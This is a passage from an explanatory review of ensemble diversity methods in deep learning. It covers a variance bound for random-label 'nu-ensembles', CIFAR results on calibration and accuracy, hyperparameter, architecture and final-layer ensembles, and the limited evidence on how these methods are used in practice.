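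$$\frac{1}{K}\left[\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^2+(K-1)\frac{1}{K^2}\right]=\frac{K-1}{K^2}$$

3. If it is not, every member gives the true class 0, and the variance is zero.
4. The second-order bound subtracts half the variance, so the average amount subtracted is

$$\frac{K}{c}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K^2}=\frac{K-1}{2cK}$$

For four members and four classes this is 3/32, or about 0.094. For ten members and 100 classes it is only 0.0045.

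The bound also contains a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and memorising random labels may increase this penalty. The variance is not guaranteed to outweigh it. In the four-class example, the variance comes from each member giving its full support to a different class, so the ensemble gives every class 25% on each unlabelled image. Training therefore makes the ensemble unsure about images that resemble the training data, which would explain why the method improves calibration without improving accuracy.

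Pitas and Arbel tested ensembles of ten networks on 1,000 labelled CIFAR images and 5,000 unlabelled ones:

| | Accuracy, independent | Accuracy, nu | ECE, independent | ECE, nu | NLL, independent | NLL, nu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 52.2% | 51.4% | 0.184 | 0.131 | 2.198 | 1.650 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 52.9% | 52.6% | 0.096 | 0.010 | 1.714 | 1.449 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 13.6% | 13.4% | 0.197 | 0.135 | 7.700 | 4.892 |

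On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, Masegosa's objective had an even lower ECE (0.103) and a lower NLL (1.454), but its accuracy was only 49.2%. A2D was also less accurate than nu-ensembles in every test. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, nu-ensembles matched the accuracy of independent training and were again better calibrated.

The calibration gain shrank as the labelled set grew. With a Wide ResNet and 10,000 labelled images, it persisted on CIFAR-100 but disappeared on CIFAR-10. With more labelled data, the random labels made calibration worse. Pitas and Arbel can't yet predict when the method stops helping, but users can check on held-out data by comparing it with a random-label weight of zero, which is equivalent to independent training.

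On CIFAR-100, assigning equal probability to all 100 classes gives an NLL of 4.605, and both ensembles in the last row did worse than that. They were extremely overconfident, and temperature scaling might have fixed much of that without random labels. The main comparison has no temperature-scaled baseline, although it used 5,000 labelled validation images for tuning, five times as many as the networks trained on. Someone with so few labels would normally train on most of them.

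The method is simple to run because the members don't need to exchange information and can train on separate machines. The extra computation is small only if the unlabelled set is small. In this test, each pass through the data covered 6,000 images instead of 1,000.

### Varying settings, architectures and final layers

Hyperparameter ensembles, which Florian Wenzel and colleagues proposed in 2020, train members independently and give each its own random start and its own settings, such as the learning rate and the dropout rate in each layer. According to Pitas and Arbel, these ensembles consistently beat standard ones. Training needs no new loss and no communication between machines. A user who has already searched over settings may have suitable members left over.

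Other methods vary the inputs each member receives. One trains members on differently processed images, for example after an edge-detection filter, so that they rely on different features. Another trains each member to ignore a different kind of change to an image. In both, the user chooses the differences in advance instead of using a diversity term to find them during training. This works only if the user knows which differences are likely to matter.

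Varying the architecture is less promising, since it gave only a slight advantage in the tests by Abe and colleagues.

The option that needs the least compute puts many small final layers on one shared network, so only the last step runs more than once. The 2026 covariance method described earlier made these layers much more diverse when the shared network was frozen, but had far less effect when the two were trained together. Its objective therefore suits people who already have a trained network and want to add uncertainty estimates. More diverse final layers can't recover information that the shared network has discarded, so they are only a partial substitute for separate networks.

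### What is known about everyday use

According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, independent deep ensembles are among the most widely used practical methods for estimating a model's uncertainty because they are simple and work well. Its leading physics example is NNPDF, a long-running project that estimates how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. NNPDF trains each network on its own resampled version of the measurements and uses the spread among the networks as the error bar. The networks' diversity comes from the uncertainty in the data, without any repulsive term.

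DICE has also proved hard to reuse. Pitas and Arbel tried to include it in their comparison but could not get it to converge reliably, even after corresponding with its authors. Dereka and colleagues had the same trouble on ImageNet.

It is unknown how many working products use ensembles trained with a diversity term. Companies seldom publish their training recipes, so a shortage of published deployments is weak evidence that nobody uses the methods. Research papers are equally weak evidence of continued use, since a laboratory may test a repulsive ensemble once and then drop it. It is reasonable to infer from the extra resources required, the small gains and the review's judgement that most people still train ensemble members independently, but nobody seems to have counted.
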